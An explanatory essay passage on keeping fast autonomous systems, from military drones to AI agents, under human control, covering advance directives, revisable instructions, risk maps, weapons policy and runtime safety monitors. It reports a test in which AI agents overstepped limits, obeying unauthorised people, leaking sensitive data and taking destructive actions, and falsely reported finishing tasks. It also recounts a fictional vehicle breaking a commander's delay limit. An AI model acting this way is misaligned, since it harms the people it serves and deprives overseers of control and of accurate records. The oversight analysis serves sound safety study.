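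Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, and a sensible human driver would probably have done the same. But the commander's limit on delay mattered only at this point in the story, and the vehicle exceeded it. A drone that struck outside its permitted area because the target was important would be acting on the same principle. Designers therefore have to decide beforehand which limits a machine may break to achieve its purpose. The story also can't show how often a real machine would judge correctly, because its writers chose the ending.

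### Rehearsing decisions before they arise

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) had already used the phrase for a different proposal, the advance control directive. It adapts the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. A commander would likewise authorise a machine's actions in advance, while there is time to think, for a period when nobody will be able to intervene.

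Simulation would let commanders rehearse at a speed that suits people. For cyber defences that react faster than anyone can follow, they would slow the simulation down and work through each decision. For a surveillance vessel that spends long periods crossing empty ocean, they would speed it up so that events came often enough to hold their attention. Devitt suspects that this job would suit a different kind of officer, one who enjoys detail and hypothetical cases more than the pressure of battle.

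The finished directive would describe the machine and the conditions it needs, and list its permitted missions and the legal obligations that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and identify who is responsible for each function. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records each machine must keep. A signature would mean little if the person signing had not received the relevant facts, as with medical consent.

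Devitt concedes that the record of care directives in medicine is discouraging. Much research has found that they fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly near the end of life, and no conversation covers every combination of illness and treatment. Devitt replies that designers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine won't revise the agreement. This is a good answer for a smart torpedo, one of Devitt's own examples. It helps less with a general-purpose agent, which people use because it can handle situations that nobody listed.

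### Instructions that people keep revising

Baum and colleagues address situations that the instructions don't list by keeping the instructions always open to revision. They call these revisable instructions a normative agenda. Their example is again the research leader's correspondence assistant, which works in a repeating cycle of specification, action and inspection.

During specification, the leader writes down purposes, such as answering routine letters, and authorisation boundaries, such as which files the agent may send and to whom. She adds considerations for cases that the rules don't settle, for example that supervising students matters to her and that unpublished work is confidential. She also sets escalation triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must hand a decision back to her, such as uncertainty, a new situation, high stakes, or behaviour that has drifted over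 many actions. She can test a draft on a simulated agent before relying on it.

The agent then acts without asking her about each letter. Three kinds of mechanism keep it to the agenda. Training shapes how it responds to reasons, built-in restrictions block some actions regardless of its inclinations, and outside barriers such as monitors stop it or call her in. She therefore still intervenes in real time, but on occasions she has chosen beforehand.

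When she inspects the agent's work, she looks for patterns across many actions. The agent may have forwarded unpublished manuscripts half a dozen times, each time for a good reason, but in total spread confidential work more widely than she would accept. She realises that her own standard is stricter than the rule she wrote, and revises the agenda. Inspection can follow a single action, a day's work or a longer period. Her revision has to reach the agent quickly, or the next inspection will examine behaviour from before the change.

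Baum and colleagues identify four ways for this arrangement to fail:

- Specification fails if the leader writes an incomplete or unsuitable agenda, perhaps one that leaves out her students.
- Translation fails if the system can't put a sound agenda into a form that guides the agent. For instance, it might reduce "protect unpublished work" to a list of forbidden file names.
- Compliance fails if the agent has usable instructions and breaks them.
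- Inspection fails if nobody compares the agent's behaviour with the agenda, either because the leader doesn't look or because the records don't allow it.

The leader answers for a poor agenda and skipped inspections. The provider answers for failures of translation and compliance, and for records that no human could read. Baum and colleagues also hold that the leader must account for harm within her role even when she did nothing wrong, although having to explain the harm doesn't mean she deserves blame for it.

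Compliance failures have the most direct evidence. Baum and colleagues cite a live test by Shapira and colleagues in which working agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions. Some agents also reported completing tasks they had not completed. False reports are especially damaging to advance control because inspection depends on the record, and if it is wrong, the leader will revise her agenda in response to events that never happened.

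Another weakness of the cycle is that it relies on learning from mistakes after they occur. That may be tolerable when the mistake is a declined meeting, but not when it involves a missile. Baum and colleagues accept that people should delay deploying a high-risk system that can't meet their requirements. Their account also covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and leaves out deployments in which several people share oversight or agents negotiate with each other, both of which are common in military hierarchies.

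### Limits drawn on a map

In war, the limits have to be cautious enough before launch, because reviewing a strike afterwards can't undo it. Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes a way to set them in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). Approving each strike requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with enough attention, and Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Jamming often cuts the link hundreds of metres before impact. Where links survive, operators report more engagements than they can properly review. In Carey's view, an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds is only signing off on its choices. Carey wants responsibility to rest on decisions that commanders can make slowly and with good information.

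Two of those decisions matter most. First, a commander chooses a program, which sets the kinds of target a machine may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. Second, the commander divides the area of operations into cells, gives each one a risk rating and a limit on autonomy, and sets a time when the permission expires. Each machine also has a certified rating for each program, based on how confident people are that it can carry out that program.

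Suppose a drone is rated to attack armoured vehicles by itself, but only in low-risk cells. Its route crosses a friendly platoon's position, then a village with a hospital, then open ground with no civilians or friendly troops. The commander permits full autonomy over the open ground from 14:00 to 14:30. In the other two cells, the commander requires either direct human control or a higher rating than this drone has.

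While the drone crosses the first two cells, it cannot attack unless an operator has a working link. At 14:05 it reaches the open ground, where it may strike an armoured vehicle without an operator's approval. At 14:30 that permission expires, and the drone switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new permission. This mode is its safe default, the behaviour an edge component falls back on when it lacks authorisation or loses its link. The drone carries the map and a clock, so nobody has to send it a message to trigger these changes.

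The drone still has to know where it is. When jamming blocks satellite navigation, it can estimate its position from its own movements, but the estimate drifts. Carey treats this drift as something engineers can measure, and would not certify a drone to operate autonomously in a cell if the drone's position were too uncertain. Engineers could apply this by shrinking each cell by the possible error on each side, as the planner in the maze does with its corridors. If the estimate drifted by 20 metres a minute, for example, the usable width of a one-kilometre cell would shrink to 600 metres after ten minutes and to zero after 25.

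Carey would let a machine with a high enough rating choose targets by itself even in the map's most sensitive cells, such as one with a hospital. The proposal therefore relies heavily on the certificates, which Carey admits don't guarantee safety.

The scheme is more convincing on accountability. Every boundary has an author, a time and an expiry, so investigators can ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly and whether the machine's rating was obtained honestly. Armed forces also have long experience with such rules, including no-fire areas and "kill boxes" that they open and close at set times.

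### Aegis and the Swedish test

Warships with the Aegis combat system already work from limits set in advance. As Carey describes it, the commander chooses among doctrines that give the system different degrees of autonomy against different expected threats. The system then acts within the chosen doctrine, without the commander approving each interception. David Omand, a former director of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, has proposed a more general version in which commanders would assign weights to the considerations in the law of war, the machine would optimise across them, and a log would show who had set the weights.

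A ship's commander has advantages that a drone operator lacks. The ship moves slowly, mostly defends itself and has many people aboard for each machine, so it can wait while the commander selects a doctrine. An attack drone may need three different sets of rules in one flight, and changing them from a distance requires a communications link, which jamming cuts off. Using the most cautious rules throughout would lose most of the benefit of autonomy. Carey adds the map so that the rules can change without a link.

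In a Swedish test in winter 2026, a drone worked within limits that people had set beforehand. The arms maker BAE Systems Bofors supplied the aircraft and the start-up Scaleout Systems the software. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the best target, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

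People also set the mission's parameters and pressed the button to start it. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* says that software on board then ranked the targets using mission requirements and live data about the surroundings. The mission needed no communication, although a pilot stood by as a failsafe. In a separate flight described by Tom's Hardware, Scaleout's software analysed 30 images a second while the drone flew at about 20 metres a second, or about one image every 67 centimetres. Nobody could approve decisions at that rate, but people can choose the area and the kinds of target.

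The test is good evidence that a cheap onboard computer can find and strike a target within preset limits. It is much weaker evidence that people can keep those limits correct, because a map has little time to go out of date in 320 seconds and the pilot could have dealt with a surprise. Accidents are a harder test of preset limits than demonstrations are.

In another trial, Scaleout degraded and then cut the link to a computer on the ground. The computer kept analysing images and logging its detections. When the link returned, it sent the log, with critical alerts before routine data. People need such a log for the inspection that Baum and colleagues describe, but they receive it only after the events it records.

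### When the limits no longer fit

One objection to limits set in advance is that they go out of date. If a bus full of civilians drives onto the open ground at 14:10, the drone's map will still class the cell as low-risk for another 20 minutes. The drone's sensors may detect the bus, but the commander's judgement about the cell no longer holds. Limits can also be too coarse. If a single farmhouse stands in one corner of the cell, the commander has to restrict the whole square kilometre or accept the risk to whoever lives there.

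Smaller cells and shorter permissions reduce both problems, but they require more human decisions. An area ten kilometres square contains 100 cells of one square kilometre. If each needs a fresh decision every 30 minutes, commanders make 200 decisions an hour, or one every 18 seconds. Halving both the width of the cells and the duration of the permissions multiplies the number of decisions by eight, to one every 2.25 seconds. Commanders then face the same problem as the operator who approves targets within seconds.

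Carey accepts that getting the map right, and keeping it right as a battle moves, is "the real work", but argues that commanders can make the cells large enough to allow careful decisions, even though they can't choose how fast individual targets appear. Military staffs already collect the intelligence this would require. Carey also expects AI to become better than people at classifying cells, and would welcome machine-drafted maps as long as people make the final decisions.

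The first part of this reply is persuasive. A commander who falls behind can let permissions expire, and the machines will then do less. But this means losing military opportunities, so commanders may feel pressure to make permissions last longer than their information justifies. The suggestion about machine-drafted maps is weaker, because a commander who approves hundreds of them an hour would merely be signing off on the machine's work, which is the practice Carey criticises.

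Baum and colleagues would handle surprises with escalation triggers, which make an agent hand back control when a situation is new or uncertain. This works only if the agent recognises that something is new and can reach a person. If the link is down, the trigger can make a drone stop, but a person can't make a better decision for it.

Supporters of advance control also disagree about what a system should do when its preset limits don't fit the situation and no person responds. Carey's drone becomes more restricted, while the ambulance in the story by Hepworth and colleagues loosens its own limits. Each default suits its own case, because a strike drone that holds back usually loses only a target, but if an ambulance holds back, its patient may die. No default is safe for everyone when a warship is under missile attack, because firing by mistake could destroy an airliner and holding fire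 could get the crew killed.

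## The view that fast autonomy must be restricted because review becomes a formality

Supporters of restriction would keep fast machines out of situations where nobody has time to review their actions and no default is safe. In their view, approval counts as control only if the person who gives it knows enough to refuse. As machines speed up, people still have the right to refuse but no longer know enough to use it. Supporters therefore argue that lawmakers and designers should forbid actions that people can't review, or slow them down until people can.

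### Formal and real authority

The same loss of control can happen in companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, top executives have the right to reject any project a division proposes, but they often approve it because the division knows far more about it.

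In their model, a principal has the formal authority and an agent proposes projects. The principal learns how good the projects are with probability $E$, and the agent with probability $e$. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed one approves the agent's proposal, because anything she chose blindly might be worse. The agent therefore has real authority whenever he is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability

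$$(1 - E)\,e$$

Suppose the agent is a machine that is informed 90% of the time. If its supervisor can study 80% of decisions well enough to judge them, the machine has real authority over 18% of decisions. If it speeds up until she can study only 10%, its share rises to 81%, although her formal authority is unchanged.

The damage depends on how closely the machine's aims match hers. Aghion and Tirole measure this with $\alpha$, the share of the best possible gain that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, her expected share of the best possible gain is

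$$E + (1 - E)\,e\,\alpha$$

When her attention falls from 80% to 10%, this share drops from 96% to 83% with a well-matched machine ($\alpha = 0.9$) and from 85% to 34% with a badly matched one ($\alpha = 0.3$). The case for restriction is therefore much stronger for machines whose aims people can't verify.

The model also explains why supervisors stop checking good machines. The value of a little more checking is proportional to $1 - \alpha e$, which is 0.75 when $\alpha$ and $e$ are both 0.5 but only 0.19 when both are 0.9. So a sensible supervisor will check a better machine's proposals less, even if she isn't lazy or tired.

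In a company, this inattention encourages subordinates to show more initiative, because they expect fewer of their proposals to be overruled. That benefit mostly disappears in a radio network, because the scheduler runs the same way whether or not its operator is watching.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits dangerous machines less well in one respect. In the model, an uninformed principal approves the agent's proposal because it is, on average, at least as good as doing nothing. If the proposal might be a strike on a hospital, refusing could be the better default. Aghion and Tirole note that when one of the likely projects would cause a loss, an uninformed principal can still use her authority by withholding approval until the agent provides verifiable evidence that rules that project out. Designers could require the same of a weapon, but only if an operator had time to check the evidence.

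Aghion and Tirole also consider a case where the agent can start without approval and the principal can stop him later, but at some loss to herself. She then intervenes only when his choice would cause her a greater loss than reversing it would. A person on the loop is in the principal's position. With a fast edge component, the loss from reversal can grow within seconds, and once the damage is permanent, the power to stop the machine is useless.

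### The person left to watch

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described a similar problem in automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process partly because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the tasks they couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. By then the operators' skills have faded from lack of practice, and an emergency demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge also cites research in which even motivated people couldn't watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour.

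Training can slow the loss of skill, but it can't solve another problem Bainbridge identifies. When a computer is given a decision because it is faster than people and weighs more factors, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, because if human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is a poor test of the computer's answer.

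An operator who can't do the job may still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares such operators to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human bears the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Elish argues that blaming the pilots hides how automation helped leave them unprepared.

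On this account, a powerless reviewer is worse than none, because an army or company can attribute a decision to someone who didn't really make it. A reviewer's signature alone therefore doesn't satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

Air defence has the longest military record of such arrangements. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts (2021) examined systems that have had automated functions for decades, and accidents such as the Patriot missile's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003. They argue that operators need to understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's recommendations. Operators often lacked these things. Bode and Watts also contend that armed forces came to treat a minimal human role as normal through everyday practice, before diplomats had discussed what that role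 should be. Accidents don't show how often operators performed well, so they are better evidence that nominal control exists than of how common it is.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, conducted by the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog of the US Congress. Officials on three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although the Pentagon's guidelines encourage it. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so monitoring plans may still follow. But the office that helps teach those guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

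### Which weapons to forbid

In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) calls for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the treaty would limit the types of target and the area, duration, situations and scale of use. These limits resemble the permissions on Carey's map. The ICRC therefore accepts advance limits as a form of control over some weapons, but it would reject a weapon that targets people directly, whatever limits the map set.

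Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons that target people, an issue the draft text for the UN talks didn't address. The campaign warns that a growing focus on compliance with international law could draw attention away from meaningful human control. It wanted states to open negotiations in 2026 and complete them within a year.

Diplomats have held these talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict particular kinds of weapon. According to Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, the chair moved the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the draft's section on existing law to its section on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. Some observers wanted stronger wording, under which people would always retain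 judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

The United States rejected the term "human control" and, at the March session, proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead (Varella 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*). Many delegations objected that this wording was too weak to protect civilians or uphold the law.

Whether the treaty requires control as well as judgement matters for any weapon that people can't correct in flight. A commander can exercise judgement before launching a drone but have no influence over it afterwards. If the treaty required only judgement, careful planning might be enough, even for a drone with no communications link. If it also required control, the commander would have to keep some way to intervene or argue that limits set before launch counted as control.

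Before the November talks in Geneva, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The effort failed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and the talks ended in the two-year extension. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Campaigners accused Russia and the United States of obstructing stronger language.

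Stop Killer Robots points out that supporters of a treaty have another route, because a majority of the convention's parties, 65 or more, can call a negotiating conference. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. But some of them might not vote to bypass the consensus, and a treaty reached this way wouldn't bind countries that stayed out.

### What American policy requires

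The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and it sets out how officials may approve such weapons. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop, but the directive doesn't say this. When the Pentagon issued the current version, the official in charge of the policy told Breaking Defense (2023) and other outlets that it prohibits no particular weapon.

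Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before the military fields them. They must verify, for example, that a weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intends or, if it can't, will break off or ask an operator for further input. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That correction is for later missions, because it may come too late for the attack in which somebody noticed the fault.

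The directive exempts some weapons from this senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles by firing at objects, such as incoming missiles, in attacks that are sudden or overwhelming in number. It defines a supervised system as one that its operator can stop before it does unacceptable damage, which is close to requiring correction time to be shorter than time to harm. The exemption therefore covers the attacks that leave the operator the least time to intervene. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

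A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline.

CSIS wants the new version to cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone or missile that hits them. This would close a gap in the oversight of layered systems like Scout AI's, where a review of the drone alone could miss the planning model that sent it.

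Other American policy is moving towards less direct human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. The new text describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says that future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

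In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that passive monitoring isn't enough. They propose compulsory checkpoints, with a person in the loop, whenever a situation crosses a set threshold of risk. They would still allow more autonomy when time is short, provided there were safeguards, so the fastest systems might have the fewest checkpoints. They don't test whether people would make better decisions at these checkpoints.

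### Stop buttons and approval gates

Civilian law has a similar restriction. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

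The EU AI Act classifies systems by purpose, not speed. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) classify an agent that screens job applications as high-risk. An agent that writes and deploys code is normally subject to lighter requirements, although it might do more damage in a minute. The researchers also conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. The oversight rule therefore effectively bans such agents.

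A stop button shortens only the last steps of a correction. It doesn't help anyone notice that something is wrong.

An approval gate gives people time to notice a mistake before it takes effect. Designers can reserve gates for irreversible actions and let the agent do everything else without approval. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions to complete a task, and only two of them, paying an invoice and deleting customer records, can't be undone. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on every action needs 50 minutes. If she reviews only those two, she can spend five minutes on each, ten times as long, and finish in ten minutes. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she has raised $E$ for the irreversible actions and accepted that it is zero for the rest.

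The agent can keep working while it waits, as long as it chooses tasks that don't depend on the answer. If approval takes $W$ minutes and the agent has $I$ minutes of independent work, the gate delays the whole task by

$$\max(0,\ W - I)$$

If the wait is five minutes, three minutes of other work reduces the delay to two minutes, and five or more reduces it to zero.

A gate also has to catch enough mistakes to justify the delay. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $r$ the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, $H$ the harm each one would do, and $V$ the cost of the delay. Ignoring the reviewer's pay and any good actions she blocks, the gate is worthwhile if

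$$p\,r\,H > V$$

Suppose each order is for €50,000, and 1% of orders are mistakes that lose the full amount. A reviewer who catches 80% of these mistakes saves an average of €400 per order. A reviewer who approves almost everything and catches only 5% saves €25 per order, but the delay costs just as much. This supports the demand that reviewers either check orders properly or not review them at all.

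Approval gates work less well when people can't easily tell which acts are irreversible. An email may seem minor, but nobody can unsend it. Reversible acts can also add up to harm that nobody can undo, as when the research leader's assistant declines one student meeting after another. And if an agent builds on work that is still awaiting approval, a refusal would discard more and more work, which puts pressure on the reviewer to say yes. While it waits, the agent therefore has to work only on tasks that don't depend on the approval.

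### Taking the profit out of speed

Financial markets offer a different kind of restriction, which reduces what people gain by being fast. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved, the other followed a moment later, and the first trader to exploit the gap made a profit. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical gap shrank from 97 milliseconds to 7. Faster equipment changed which traders profited, but the typical profit from each gap stayed about the same.

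They propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then execute them together in an auction at a single price. Traders in the same batch compete on price, so arriving first no longer wins. If one trader is faster than another by $\delta$ and each interval lasts $\tau$, the extra speed matters only when news arrives during the last $\delta$ of an interval. That is a fraction

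$$\frac{\delta}{\tau}$$

of the time. An advantage of 0.1 milliseconds would matter in a 100-millisecond auction only 0.1% of the time.

The American exchange IEX uses a simpler restriction called a speed bump. It sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, so the exchange can update the prices of certain orders already on its book before faster traders exploit the outdated prices.

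Batch auctions and speed bumps don't give a person time to review a trade, though a circuit breaker, which halts trading for minutes, might. But they do reduce the pressure to build ever faster systems, because every order on an exchange passes through the exchange's computers and traders there can't ignore the rule. Traders can move to another exchange, however, so a rule that covers the whole market is stronger than one exchange's policy.

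### Opponents who don't slow down

The case for restriction is most convincing where delay does little harm, as with a large purchase, or where one authority can slow everyone down, as on an exchange. War often meets neither condition. A crew that waits for approval to shoot down an approaching missile may lose the ship. Where jamming cuts the link to drones, an army that requires approval for each strike may have to leave them on the ground while its opponent keeps flying its own.

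The ICRC's best reply is that states banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread and can do the same for the worst autonomous weapons. But autonomy is harder to verify than a laser, because a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can look identical, and a software update might turn one into the other. Armies also have more to gain by cheating, since autonomy is more useful to them than blinding lasers were.

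The treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, which the ICRC also cites, are closer parallels because armies valued those weapons. Most countries joined the mine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave the mine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The ban was hardest to sustain among countries facing an opponent that had never accepted it.

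A narrower ban would hold up better against the argument that an enemy's speed leaves no time for human approval. That argument is strong for intercepting missiles, but much weaker for weapons that search for individual people, where waiting often means only losing a target. States could ban the second kind and still allow fast missile defence. This compromise fits both the ICRC's proposal and the exemptions in Directive 3000.09. But it would still leave air defence crews, who Bode and Watts found had very little control, supervising systems that act too fast for them to review.

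AI suppliers face the same difficulty when they set limits alone. Varella recounts that Anthropic, which forbids using its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, refused to change its terms for the US Department of War. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. OpenAI's contract reportedly bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". The clause is only as strict as those rules, and the central requirement of Directive 3000.09 is human judgment.

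## The view that fast automatic supervisors can hold the edge to human limits

A contract clause that forbids a company to let its weapons act alone can't stop a drone in mid-air, so supporters of automatic supervision want a second machine to do that. People write the limits at their own pace, and a supervisor as fast as the edge component checks each action against them and steps in when necessary. Corrections then don't have to wait for a person to read a report and decide. The edge component can keep its speed, and people don't have to trust it to obey its own limits.

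### A backup and a switch

In runtime assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over when a complex controller is about to leave its safe limits. The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Sha proposed keeping one part of the system simple enough to verify. He doubted the view, held by many engineers, that a system became more robust if it contained several differently written programs.

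Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast new sorting method may contain errors that nobody has found, but a computer can easily check that the finished list is in order and complete. If the list fails the check, the computer sorts the original again with an older, slower method that mathematicians have proved correct, so the final list is always right. But a drone can't undo a crash, so machines that move need the check before they act.

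Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out how this works. At every control step:

1. The complex controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach if it carried out that command.
3. If the backup controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the switch lets the command through.
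4. If it couldn't, the switch sends the backup's command to the motors instead.

Under the test in step 3, a state is safe only if the machine is within its limits now and the backup can keep it there. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

The guarantee can be proved one step at a time. Suppose the machine starts in a safe state, meaning one from which the backup can keep it safe. If the proposed command leads to another safe state, the switch allows it. If it doesn't, the backup acts and keeps the machine safe. The next state is safe either way, so the same reasoning covers every later step. If the switch waited one step longer, the guarantee would fail, because the machine could reach a state from which the backup can't recover.

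This argument assumes nothing about the complex controller, so engineers can retrain or replace it without verifying the whole system again.

For a car approaching a wall, the last safe moment is easy to calculate. A car at speed $v$ whose brakes slow it at rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If its supervisor takes $t$ seconds to respond and the car holds its speed meanwhile, the distance $d$ to the wall must satisfy

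$$d > vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

This is the condition that correction time be shorter than time to harm, expressed as a distance. A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h), with brakes that slow it by 8 metres a second every second, needs 25 metres to stop. A monitor that responds in 0.05 seconds adds 1 metre to that distance, while a person who takes 3 seconds adds 60. The person would therefore have to step in 85 metres from the wall, but the monitor can wait until 26 metres. A fast supervisor both prevents the crash and gives the complex controller more room to work in.

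The backup also needs a safe action it can take. Hobbs and colleagues note that a car can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Runtime assurance can't help when no such action exists, as with the warship under missile attack.

In a layered system, each layer can have its own monitor. Hobbs and colleagues describe a drone with separate monitors for stability, steering commands, the route and the tasks the mission planner assigns. In a hierarchy like Scout AI's, the task monitor could reject a bad task before any drone received it.

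### Filters that intervene gradually

A Simplex switch does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely. A safety filter makes smaller changes earlier. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe filters built around a function $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. For the car, $h$ is the spare distance, $d - v^2/2b$. In its simplest form, the filter requires that

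$$\dot{h} \geq -\gamma h$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. The spare distance may shrink, but each second by no more than a fixed proportion $\gamma$ of what is left, so it never falls below zero. From the commands that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for.

For the car, the condition puts a ceiling on its acceleration $a$:

$$a \leq b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right)$$

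With the same speed and brakes as before, and $\gamma$ set at 0.5 per second, the ceiling falls as the wall gets closer.

| Distance to wall | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed | What the car may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 75 m | +7 m/s² | almost anything |
| 65 m | 40 m | 0 | hold its speed |
| 45 m | 20 m | −4 m/s² | brake at half strength or harder |
| 25 m | 0 m | −8 m/s² | brake fully |

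(Each row assumes that the car is still travelling at 20 metres a second. In practice, the filter would have slowed it before the last two.)

Ames and colleagues prove that the filter also steers the system back to the safe region if noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly outside. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applied the method to cruise control and lane keeping within the physical limits of the car's controls.

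Engineers disagree about which approach runs more smoothly. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a switch can chatter, flicking back and forth between the two controllers, which wears out parts and jolts passengers. They say filters avoid this but need more computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) attributes chattering to safety filters and recommends Simplex for small computers. It adds that switching rules worked out in advance need little computing power to run but can be too cautious.

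Both approaches are only as reliable as their model of the machine. If ice reduces the car's deceleration to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 100 metres to stop, and a monitor that still assumes dry road will brake 75 metres too late. Engineers could make the monitor always assume ice, but the car would then have to stay 100 metres from every obstacle even on dry road.

### Pulling up an F-16

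In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The student's instructor saw the dive from another aircraft and ordered a recovery by radio three times. The order came in time, but the only person who could carry it out was unconscious. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

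Auto GCAS continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path comes within a safety buffer of the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre. This is the Simplex switching rule with a human pilot as the complex controller.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the collision-avoidance system's three design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. According to the FAA VAIL Project, this order means that if the system can't be sure that acting would make things safer, it does nothing and leaves the pilot in control.

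The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, trigger it by hand or turn the system off. A second setting has smaller buffers for deliberate low flying. The system doesn't activate during landing or mid-air refuelling.

To find out how late the system should act, engineers ran a 1995 study in which test pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. The engineers concluded that pilots wouldn't regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Avoiding nuisance recoveries mattered because pilots could switch the system off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false alarm would probably make them do so. Hobbs and colleagues report that having the off switch helped pilots trust the system.

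The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. This record is the best evidence that a machine can enforce a limit set by people when no person could. But this limit is unusually easy to enforce, because terrain is fixed and mapped, and everyone agrees that aircraft shouldn't hit it.

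### Permission outside the model

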